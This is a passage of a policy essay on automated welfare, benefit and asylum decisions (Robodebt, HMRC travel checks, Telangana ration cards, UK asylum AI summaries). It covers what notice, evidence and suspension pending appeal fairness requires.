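Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging over a whole year. Until November 2019, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income. For many people, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the year and treated the difference as a debt, as economist Peter Whiteford explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* in The Conversation.

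Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and correctly receives $7,800. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. The averaging works like this:

- average income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due at that income: $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150
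- supposed debt: ($600 − $150) × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing. But a man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, and hid those earnings while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, would have the same yearly income and owe $5,850. Because both cases produce the same yearly total, that total is a good reason to ask for payslips but not to send a bill.

In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, a lawyer explains that Australian law required Centrelink to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. Robodebt in effect made recipients prove that they had not been overpaid. Victoria Legal Aid counts more than half a million inaccurate debts and describes clients searching for old payslips while Centrelink sent debt collectors or took money from their current payments.

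Nobody has calculated an error rate for Robodebt like Michigan's 93%. Deanna Amato's test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some of the people with these debts may have owed something, but averaging could not show who. The Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. The government refunded that money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

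Robodebt continued after tribunals had rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Dutch childcare benefit affair caused another kind of harm that repayment could not undo. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system that the government later called "institutionally racist". The system did not make the final decisions, and staff wrongly pursued families for fraud. Palmiotto describes how thousands of families went into debt and authorities took more than 1,000 children into care.

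### Britain's missing return flights

In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. The Home Office matched claimants with airline data and picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Passengers provide this data before travelling, so it included people who had cancelled their trips. It also left out trains and ferries, so a mother who flew to France and came home by ferry could look as if she had never returned.

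HMRC knew about these weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job and removed about one match in eight. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. The government told UK Parliament (2025) that the aim was to streamline the process. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains more specifically that the experienced staff were not available and that HMRC thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.

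HMRC stopped each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry. It then sent people who had travelled to European countries an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment. But those staff had no evidence of residence beyond the travel match, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake.

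HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs that by 27 July 2026 the department had confirmed that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and classed 9,300 as ineligible. About 61% of the completed cases were therefore wrongful suspensions. In Northern Ireland the figure was 90% (744 of 826), partly because people who fly out of Belfast may return through Dublin and cross the land border.

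The true error rate could be higher or lower than 61%. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who missed a letter. But after the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved abroad.

HMRC's pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, which was already a reason against suspending payments before confirming ineligibility. HMRC instead took the pilot as support for immediate suspension, because 61% of the people whose payments it had stopped were ineligible.

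HMRC reacted quickly once the complaints reached MPs and the press. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments after a simplified payroll check. It backdated the money, although about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. HMRC pointed to these low numbers as a sign of limited harm, but it had taken more than 22,500 calls from claimants, and few people will file a compensation claim over a few weeks' missed payments.

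### Telangana's ration cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, a family could lose access to cheap food if a computer system matched it to the wrong records. Since 2016 the state has used Samagra Vedika, which combines up to 30 government databases and uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person. For example, a family that owns a car does not qualify for a food security card, so the system marks an applicant as ineligible if it links her household to a car. Officials could disagree with the system but had to give reasons and evidence.

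Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The system wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She found the real owner and showed officials the evidence. They accepted that the system was wrong about the car, but then refused her because they said her family's income was too high. The investigation found that it was below the limit. Twelve kilograms of rice cost 12 rupees with a card and about 480 without one. She had gone more than seven years without the ration when the article appeared.

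Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all the cancellations, since it only began as a pilot in 2016. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported that India's Supreme Court ordered the state in April 2022 to check all the cancelled cards in person. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a new check, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471.

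The journalists conclude that officials had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. But that figure is the approval rate among processed applications, so, like a success rate on appeal, it leaves out everyone who did not apply. About 1.4 million of the 1.9 million cancelled cards did not lead to an application. Bee's experience also suggests that officials may have turned down eligible people a second time.

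Even winning in court did not always bring food. Maher Bee, whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his leg, also lost out on subsidised rice because of a car the family did not own. In November 2023 the High Court held that she was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued new ones. She buys the same rice from dealers who divert it and charge about three times the official price.

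The state's senior IT official, Jayesh Ranjan, argued that the old system of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Using records has an advantage here, because it leaves less room for an official to ask for a bribe. Ranjan later told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, that the algorithm had become up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications. But a system can catch 95% of ineligible applicants and still reject many eligible ones.

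### The cost of leaving payments alone

Agencies have good reasons to look for mismatches. HMRC lost about £270 million to child benefit fraud and error in 2025–26, or 2% of what it paid out. A parent can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad may keep receiving money for years. HMRC estimates that the 2025 checks saved £60 million, even with the mistakes.

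Losses can be much larger in an emergency. Michigan probably paid out $8.5 billion in fraudulent unemployment claims over 19 months of the pandemic, according to WCSY's *Michigan Likely Overpaid Billions In Unemployment Benefits* (2021). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports that investigators had charged 162 people and recovered more than $90 million by the end of 2023. By contrast, the Robodebt commissioner found that fraud in Australian welfare was "miniscule", according to a government briefing released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

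These losses justify checking claims, but they don't show that an agency has to stop payments first. Child benefit averages about £160 a month per family. If HMRC had written to everyone and waited a month before stopping payments, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants about £1.5 million more, or 2.5% of the £60 million it saved, and it could have reclaimed some of that. The 14,400 eligible claimants would have kept about £2.3 million that month. Waiting is riskier when criminals claim with stolen identities, because the agency may never recover the money, so it needs to check those claims before the first payment.

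### Automated checks in use now

HMRC restarted its travel checks in March 2026 with the payroll check back in place. It now gives people a month to reply before suspending their benefit, and it has added train and ferry data. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding people ineligible in nearly half of those it closed. That share could change a lot. In the first round, it rose from 8% of the cases closed by December to 41% of those closed by February, as HMRC finished the slower cases, which probably included many people who had not replied.

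Australia's problems with automation continued after Robodebt. In August 2025, its Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without anyone using that discretion.

In the United States, a law passed in July 2025 requires states to check that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, generally from January 2027. Earning 80 times the federal hourly minimum wage, or $580 a month, also counts. States must use existing data where they can. If the data don't show whether a person meets the requirement, that person has 30 days to respond before losing coverage. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the requirement would leave about five million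 more people uninsured by 2034, but it did not say how many of them would have met the requirement.

Michigan's mistake could easily recur here, because American employers generally report wages to states by the quarter. Suppose a man earns $1,500 in March and nothing in January or February. His average is $500 a month, so he appears to miss the $580 minimum, although he easily met it in March. If the state treats that average as a failure, he will have to prove what he earned in March.

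### What the agency should have to show

Before an agency stops a payment, it should have evidence about the particular person and the period in question. A simple test is whether the record would look the same if the person were entitled to the payment. If it would, the agency needs other evidence that would look different if the person were entitled.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | What could settle it |
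|---|---|---|
| Wages in the same quarter as unemployment benefit | The person earned them before or after the weeks claimed | Weekly payroll figures |
| Yearly income higher than reported income | The person worked only after the benefit ended | Payslips for each fortnight |
| A flight out of the UK and no flight back | A cancelled trip, or a return by ferry or through Ireland | Payroll or school records |
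| A car registered under a similar name | The car belongs to someone else | The registered owner's address, or a home visit |

These checks take staff time, and no single record covers everyone. HMRC's payroll check helps employees, but not a self-employed mother or one who stays at home with her children. She has to rely on HMRC checking other records or on receiving its letter.

Contact should therefore count only when the agency knows that it has reached the person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court recognised a right to a hearing before the state ends welfare payments, but that right is no use to someone who never hears of the decision. Michigan sent fraud notices to an address that Kristen Mendyk had left, and the post office returned several of them. Meanwhile the state collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She should have updated her address, and she later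 signed a settlement admitting the fraud. But the agency had found her employer to take her wages, so it could also have asked the employer how to reach her.

An agency should not stop a payment only because a family has not replied. It cannot keep paying people who have moved abroad and never answer, but it can look for other evidence while it waits. If a family has not replied to a letter, a text and a call, and the children's school confirms that they left a year ago, the agency has a good case for stopping the payment. If the school confirms that the children attended last week, the agency knows that the travel record was wrong. HMRC's new process is an improvement, but it still allows a claim to end after two months without a reply. An official should at least check for signs that the family is still in the country before that happens.

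Finally, a named official should be responsible for each decision to stop a payment, and a senior official for the whole scheme. HMRC had no senior owner for its travel checks, and staff at a workshop agreed to drop the payroll check without formally assessing the risks. In Michigan, the agency director's name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by", according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. She said she had not known of any problems with the system, and a colleague testified that his advice against its fraud rules was not followed. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

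A printed name is therefore not enough. The official should have to record what evidence shows that the person was not entitled, when the agency reached her and how she replied. In most of Michigan's computer-made findings, the only evidence an official could have recorded was a mismatch or an unanswered form.

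## Telling people what was decided and how AI was used

A record of the evidence helps the affected person only if she sees it while she can still reply. To contest a decision in time, she needs six things:

1. the fact that the authority used a system, and what for
2. the system's output about her, such as a score, a match or a summary
3. the evidence behind that output
4. a way to correct it
5. the deadline for doing so
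6. help from someone who understands the process and speaks her language

Leaving out one piece of information can make the rest useless. Someone who knows the deadline but not the reason for the decision can appeal on time and still not know what to argue.

### Asylum interviews in the UK

An asylum applicant in the UK can correct the record of her interview, but she cannot see the AI summary that her caseworker receives, as Illingworth points out. The Home Office does not tell her that the summary exists. In April 2026 an MP asked how applicants learn about AI use and what happens to errors. Norris replied that the department releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants and relies on its existing quality checks. The next day he gave the same answer to a direct question about the summary and policy search tools. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed the policy in a letter that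 August.

According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the Home Office's reason, given in a freedom of information reply, is that the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. On this view, the transcript is the evidence, and the applicant has already had a chance to correct it. That would be a good answer if caseworkers always read the transcript as carefully as they did before they had summaries, but nobody has shown that they do, and many of the summaries are faulty.

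The document is a legal opinion by three barristers, which the campaign group published in March 2026. They start from the common law, the rules English judges have developed, which requires officials to decide fairly and sets a higher standard of fairness when more is at stake. A mistake about an asylum claim can lead to torture. The applicant is also well placed to notice a mistake in the summary, because it describes what she said. The barristers conclude that she has a right to know that the Home Office is using AI, to know how it is being used, and to receive the summary. They say that keeping this from her is "likely to be unlawful".

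They compare the policy with earlier failures of disclosure. In one, *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the body assessing medicines for the National Health Service had to give a drug company a working copy of its economic model, because the company could not properly test or comment on the model without one.

The barristers also rely on data protection law. The summary is the applicant's personal data, so she has a right to know why the Home Office is processing it, to see it and to have errors corrected. An exemption applies if using these rights would be likely to harm immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it could apply here. This argument looks harder for the Home Office to answer, because it holds even if every caseworker reads the whole transcript.

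The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, and the barristers had only public information. They accept that a summary would not make a decision irrational if the caseworker properly considered all the source material. They also doubt that the AI Playbook, the government's guide for departments, is legally binding as a whole. The Playbook tells officials to make people aware of an AI system and what it does so that they can contest its results. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for these tools.

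### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In two American cases, officials told people the result but could not explain it. Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgment to set the hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm that used fixed rules to sort people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a set number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

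When people asked the nurses why they had lost hours of care, the nurses blamed the computer. Only about 60 of the assessment items affected the result, and recipients had no way of knowing which. For some people, one point on one of those items could mean losing dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The software also turned out to have handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people.

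In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients argued that the state had adopted the algorithm without properly announcing it. Arkansas law requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and let people comment. A judge temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' care, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the algorithm until the state adopted it through the proper public procedure.

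The judgment therefore concerned notice to the public and did not settle what a letter to an individual must contain. Public notice can still protect individuals. If doctors or disability groups had seen the rules in advance, they might have found the cerebral palsy error before anyone lost care.

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, dealt with the letters themselves. The state used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell in 2011, the letters gave the new amount but did not explain the cut, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula because it was a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state not to cut budgets until it sent adequate notices, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

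In 2016 the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, went further and held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had built it from old records, after throwing out about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. Winmill ordered the state to explain budgets more fully, test the formula regularly and make sure that participants had a suitable representative. Better letters alone would not have made the formula reliable, but nobody could have found the bad data while the state kept the formula secret.

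| Case | What failed | What the person did have |
|---|---|---|
| UK asylum summaries | Knowledge that AI was used, the output, and a way to correct it | The transcript, and a refusal letter with an appeal deadline |
| Arkansas home care | Public notice of the algorithm, the evidence behind the result, and a practical way to correct it | The new number of hours |
| Idaho care budgets | The evidence behind the result, a practical way to correct it, and help for those who needed it | The new budget |

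### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. When a decision falls under Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor.

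The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This kind of counterfactual explanation is more useful for contesting a decision if it also includes the data the agency used, because she can then spot errors such as a debt that isn't hers.

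The judgment also weakens the trade-secret defence that Idaho used. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

An asylum applicant whose caseworker read an AI summary probably cannot use the right to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions, because an official made the decision. She can still ask for the summary under the ordinary right to access her data, if she knows or suspects it exists.

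Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which officials take part. If an authority bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm). The article sets no time limit for answering her request. National or EU law can restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

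It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponement to December 2027 covers the rules in Chapter III, including those on which systems count as high-risk. The rest of the Act generally applies from August 2026, and the right is in Chapter IX, according to European Commission's *Article 86*. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, while a claimant could reply that lawmakers chose to postpone the duties but not the remedy. The duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is in Chapter III, so it is also postponed.

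Article 86 may do little for asylum applicants even after 2027. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right does not cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, systems that write neutral interview summaries would be exempt, so an applicant could have no right to learn about a summary that left out her main reason for fleeing. Her lawyer also cannot look up high-risk migration systems, because the Act requires them to be registered in a non-public part of the EU's database.

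Johari (2026), in *A Record Corrupted Before It Is Read*, finds no duty to disclose AI in the EU's new Asylum Procedures Regulation either, but argues that non-refoulement already requires disclosure. A state must identify who needs protection, which requires an accurate record that the applicant can correct. Johari cites *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights condemned a Greek procedure that risked expelling people without seriously examining their claims. The reasoning is sound, but if a caseworker also reads the transcript, an undisclosed summary is a much smaller fault than those in Greece, so a court could accept the principle and still find no violation.

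### Designing systems that people can challenge

Researchers have proposed building ways to challenge decisions into AI systems from the start. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers let people request human review and give them and outside groups tools to examine the system. It bases these recommendations on earlier research, not on trials with people contesting real decisions. In a later project, Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a video of an imaginary contestable camera car. The civil servants could judge whether a city would run such a system, but not whether residents could use it.

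Moreira and colleagues propose a contestability score between 0 and 1. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties, including explanations, record-keeping, audits and safeguards against retaliation. Ten yes-or-no questions cover practical matters such as languages, fees, assistance and deadlines. Users rate the quality of the explanations, but the organisation assesses most of the rest. The researchers tried the score on case studies. These can reveal missing features, but not how many people would manage to correct an error.

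A combined score can also hide a disqualifying failure. If the eight properties had equal weight, a system with full marks for seven of them but no way to contest a decision would score 0.875. An authority should instead require a system to pass every item on a checklist of essentials. The researchers' formal definition includes a better measure, the success rate of the least successful group, which could reveal that people with interpreters almost never win.

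*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey, Kamar and colleagues, 2024) reports on a US workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. It recommends that agencies plan for contestability before they buy or build a system, and involve the people it will affect. The Arkansas case shows why this is good advice, but the workshop did not test whether the resulting notices work.

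An authority could test this directly and cheaply by giving 50 former applicants the transcript of an invented interview, a translated summary that omits one important fact, and the real instructions and deadline. It would then count how many found the omission and sent in a correction on time. If 40 succeeded, the true rate among similar people would probably be between 67% and 89%. The authority should run separate tests for people in detention and people who cannot read, since volunteers with time and an internet connection will do better.

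### People with days to act

Rights that depend on a request often work too slowly. Someone in the UK normally has 14 days to appeal against an asylum refusal, but an organisation has a month to answer a request for personal data. It can extend this by two months in complex cases. If the applicant asks for her summary on the day of the refusal, the deadline may pass before she receives it. The Home Office should therefore send the summary automatically, preferably before it decides the claim.

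Even a complete notice cannot make up for a deadline that is too short. The UK used to give some detained asylum applicants two working days to appeal. In *Lord Chancellor v Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal found these rules systematically unfair, because lawyers often could not take instructions and gather evidence in time. Many detained people have no lawyer. They may also have no private phone or internet access, so a notice in an online account may never reach them.

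Johari argues that people whose language and culture are furthest from a model's mostly English training data are both the most likely to get a bad summary and the least able to notice it. Johari does not measure either effect, but the second is hard to dispute, since a Tigrinya speaker who does not read English cannot check an English summary without help.

That help takes time. Saving 23 minutes per case frees about 383 hours over 1,000 cases. If an interpreter spends 15 minutes reading each summary to the applicant, that takes 250 hours. If one in five applicants asks for a correction and each correction takes 20 minutes, that adds another 67 hours. This leaves about 66 of the 383 hours, before counting the applicants' own time.

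The barristers suggest an alternative that would need much less checking. For example, software could list the transcript paragraphs in which the applicant described torture, without writing any new text. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, which she has already had a chance to correct. The list could still miss a paragraph, so the applicant should receive a copy.

### Reasons for secrecy

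The Home Office has refused to publish the summary tool's prompt (the instructions that tell the model what to write) because of concerns about cyber security and abuse. The barristers find the refusal hard to understand, but the concerns have some basis. Someone who knows the prompt might work out which phrases produce a more favourable summary and coach applicants to use them. An attacker might also find it easier to hide instructions to the model in a document.

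Neither risk justifies hiding a finished summary from the person it describes. She already knows what she said, and the summary need not reveal the prompt. The Home Office could publish the tool's general purpose and error rates, and show the prompt to an independent inspector. Illingworth reports that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have listed their summarising tools on the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has not listed its asylum tools. It says it is still completing the records, and has not given danger as a reason.

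The argument for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection. If a benefit agency announced that it investigates only unexplained deposits above $5,000, people hiding income could keep each deposit below that. But a claimant can contest a suspicion without knowing the threshold. She needs the date and amount of the deposit so she can show it was a loan from her sister. The agency can give her those facts and show the threshold only to an auditor or a judge.

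National security cases are the hardest. Open Rights Group complains that officials routinely invoke national security to refuse information about AI in the immigration system. Such a general claim should not cover an ordinary interview summary. When the evidence really is secret, British immigration law sometimes uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see it on the person's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss it with her. They can challenge a weak match, but they cannot ask her whether she was in the city on the day in question, which only she may know.

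In *AF (No 3)* (2009), a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that a person must be told enough about the allegations against them to instruct their lawyers effectively. The Court of Appeal later declined to extend this minimum to deportation on national security grounds. Secrecy is much harder to justify in ordinary asylum, deportation and benefit cases, so an authority has little reason to disclose less than this minimum in them.

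## Delaying the effect until the challenge is heard

Someone who has seen all the evidence against her can still lose her home or safety if the authority acts before anyone hears her reply. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what happens while a challenge is pending, and five designs are common.

| Design | During the challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | The person stays in the country | Most British asylum appeals |
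| Stay on request | The person stays only if a judge agrees | Deportation cases in US appeals courts |
| Removal first | The person appeals from abroad | Some British deportations of foreign offenders |
| Payment continued | The money keeps coming, but the person may have to repay it | Medicaid and food benefits in the US |
| Payment stopped | The person gets arrears after winning | HMRC's 2025 child benefit checks |

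### Stopping a benefit before or after the hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City objected that they could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped. The city gave them seven days' notice and let them reply in writing, but they could not speak to the official who decided. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a state must hold a hearing before it ends a recipient's welfare payments. The recipient must be able to speak, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

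The Court's main reason was that people on welfare have nothing else to live on. Someone wrongly cut off has to look for food and rent money while she fights the decision. Justice Black, who dissented, predicted that agencies would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. The objection is serious because a slow first payment also hurts people in need.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

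1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the likely value of extra safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the expense and work that extra safeguards would involve

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have savings or be able to claim welfare. On the second, it thought medical reports were more reliable than the disputed personal accounts in many welfare cases. George Eldridge could also see his file and reply in writing before the payments stopped. On the third, it reasoned that hearings for everyone would take staff and money, and that the government would rarely recover what it paid to people who lost.

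The parties disagreed about the error rate. Of the people who took their case to a hearing, 58.6% won, but those wins were only 3.3% of all terminations. The Court treated neither figure as decisive. As with British asylum appeals, neither shows how many of the people who did not appeal should have won.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. Getting a decision from a hearing took more than a year, and back pay would not return the house. In the 1980s Congress gave disability recipients much of what the Court had denied them. Recipients whom the agency finds no longer disabled can now ask for payments to continue during the appeal, though they may have to repay them if they lose.

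### Applying the balance to an automated system

The judges in *Mathews* had to guess at the risk of error, but an authority that reviews a random sample of its automated terminations can measure it. Let *e* be the share of challenged terminations that are wrong, *B* the monthly payment, *t* the months until a hearing and *u* the share of overpaid money that the agency never gets back. Payments to people who were entitled are not an extra cost, because the agency owed them anyway. The cost of continuing payments, for each wrongly terminated household it protects, is therefore

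(1 − *e*) × *uBt* / *e*.

Suppose a household receives $500 a month, a hearing takes two months and the agency recovers a quarter of what it overpays. If 61% of terminations are wrong, as in the completed cases from HMRC's first round of travel checks, continuing payments until the hearing costs the agency about $480 in unrecovered overpayments for each wrongly terminated household it protects. That cost rises to $1,750 if 30% of terminations are wrong, and to $36,750 if 2% are.

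Whether that is worth paying depends partly on the first *Mathews* factor. Spending $480 to keep a family fed for two months is easy to justify. Spending $36,750 is much harder to justify for a household with savings, but it may be reasonable for a disabled person who would otherwise lose her carer and enter a nursing home. The calculation assumes that the hearing corrects every error. If it corrects only half, each lasting correction costs about twice as much.

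The reasoning in *Mathews* gives little support to the automated schemes that went wrong. The Court trusted the agency's files because doctors had examined the person, but these schemes relied on an airline record or a quarterly wage average, which is much weaker evidence.

Continuing payment only on request also leaves out people who do not ask in time. US states must generally notify Medicaid recipients at least ten days before ending their coverage, and recipients keep it if they request a hearing before the end date. Someone in hospital for those ten days may miss the deadline, and someone else may not ask for fear of ending up in debt. When an automated system has a high error rate, or nobody has measured the rate, the agency should keep paying everyone until an official has checked their case.

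### The promise of return in Nken v. Holder

American deportation law requires a similar balance. Jean Marc Nken, who had sought asylum from Cameroon, asked an appeals court to delay his removal while it considered his case. Until 1996, most people in his position could stay automatically, because the court could no longer hear a case once the person had left the country. Congress then let courts keep hearing cases after a removal and repealed the automatic stay, as the Supreme Court explains in *Nken v. Holder* (2009).

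The government argued that, to get a stay, Nken had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that his removal was unlawful. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The purpose of a stay is to give judges time to decide a case, and under the government's test they would have had to decide it first. The Court told judges to consider mainly whether the person is likely to win and whether he would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, but also whether a stay would harm others and where the public interest lies.

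But the Court also held that removal is "not categorically irreparable". It reasoned that people could continue their cases from abroad, and that those who won could return and get their former status back. The Court relied on the government's brief, which described such returns as the government's "policy and practice".

The brief was misleading. The Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government before the Court, admitted in a letter to the Court that no established procedure had existed. The brief's claim rested on emails between agencies, which described officials handling a small number of returns case by case. People had to pay for their own journey back, and officials could detain them on arrival. Some people who had won their cases had faced "significant impediments" when they tried to return.

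The Office of the Solicitor General still maintained that the Court was right in principle, and pointed to a directive ICE had issued two months earlier. In it, ICE promised that, barring extraordinary circumstances, it would help people return after they won in court if the win restored their permanent residence or the government needed them present for further proceedings.

Many asylum seekers fit neither description. *Victory Denied* (Luo and McMahon, 2014) describes people who could not afford the flight and others who received conflicting instructions from ICE and American consulates. Immigration courts often refused to continue a case while the person was abroad, so someone could win in the appeals court and then be unable to return or finish the case. Luo and McMahon wrote for a university clinic that had sued the government over its return policy, but the government's letter supports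 much of their account.

Advocacy groups asked the Supreme Court in May 2012 to remove the passage about returns from its opinion, according to NIJC's *Nken v. Holder*. The Court left it in. Judges who read the opinion without the letter may still assume that a removed person can easily come back.

Under *Nken*, removal to torture does not count as reversible. But to get a stay, a person must show a specific danger and also make a strong showing that he is likely to win. An asylum seeker with a 30% chance of winning could fail this test despite a serious risk of being killed.

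### How well judges choose whom to protect

A stay on request protects people only if judges can identify the strong cases early, often from a few papers and within days. Luo and McMahon cite *Justice on the Fly*, a study by Marouf, Kagan and Gill of 1,646 cases in US appeals courts. The courts had refused a stay in about half of the appeals they later granted. Some of these people may still have lost in the end, since a successful appeal usually sends the case back for a new decision, but the judges who refused the stays had often misjudged the appeal itself.

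The outcome can also depend on the judge. In *Luck of the Draw III*, the Canadian law professor Sean Rehaag used the language model GPT-3 to extract the results of thousands of stay applications from the Federal Court's online records. Judges varied widely in how often they granted stays. Differences between the judges' cases may explain part of this variation, as with American asylum judges. Rehaag concluded that Canada should not rely heavily on stays to make its deportations fair, and that the court should try to make its decisions more consistent.

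Canada now relies more on stays. Since March 2026, people who claim asylum more than a year after first entering the country no longer get a hearing before the refugee board, an appeal on the merits or an automatic stay while a court reviews the decision. An immigration officer usually decides their cases from written documents. The government argued that genuine refugees claim promptly.

Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, tested this argument on nearly 29,000 published decisions from 2006 to 2025. About one claimant in nine had waited more than a year. People fleeing persecution over their gender or sexual orientation were overrepresented among these late claimants, and their refusals were more likely to be overturned than those of other late claimants. Late claims on other grounds did slightly worse on review than prompt ones, which gives the government's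 argument some support. Published decisions may not represent all claims, but the results suggest that the rule removes the automatic stay from a group whose claims officials often decide wrongly.

### Automatic suspension in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights gives more weight to what could happen if the decision is wrong. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), French officials held an Eritrean photographer at a Paris airport after refusing to let him enter and claim asylum. He could ask a judge for an urgent ruling, but French law allowed officials to remove him before the judge decided. The Court held that when there are substantial grounds to fear a real risk of torture or similar ill-treatment, a challenge must suspend the removal automatically. The person does not first have to persuade a judge that he will probably win, as he would under *Nken*.

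The Court requires less when removal threatens only family life. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), officials in French Guiana sent a man to Brazil less than an hour after he had applied to a court. The Strasbourg Court found a violation because he had no real chance of a ruling before he left, though it did not require automatic suspension of removal.

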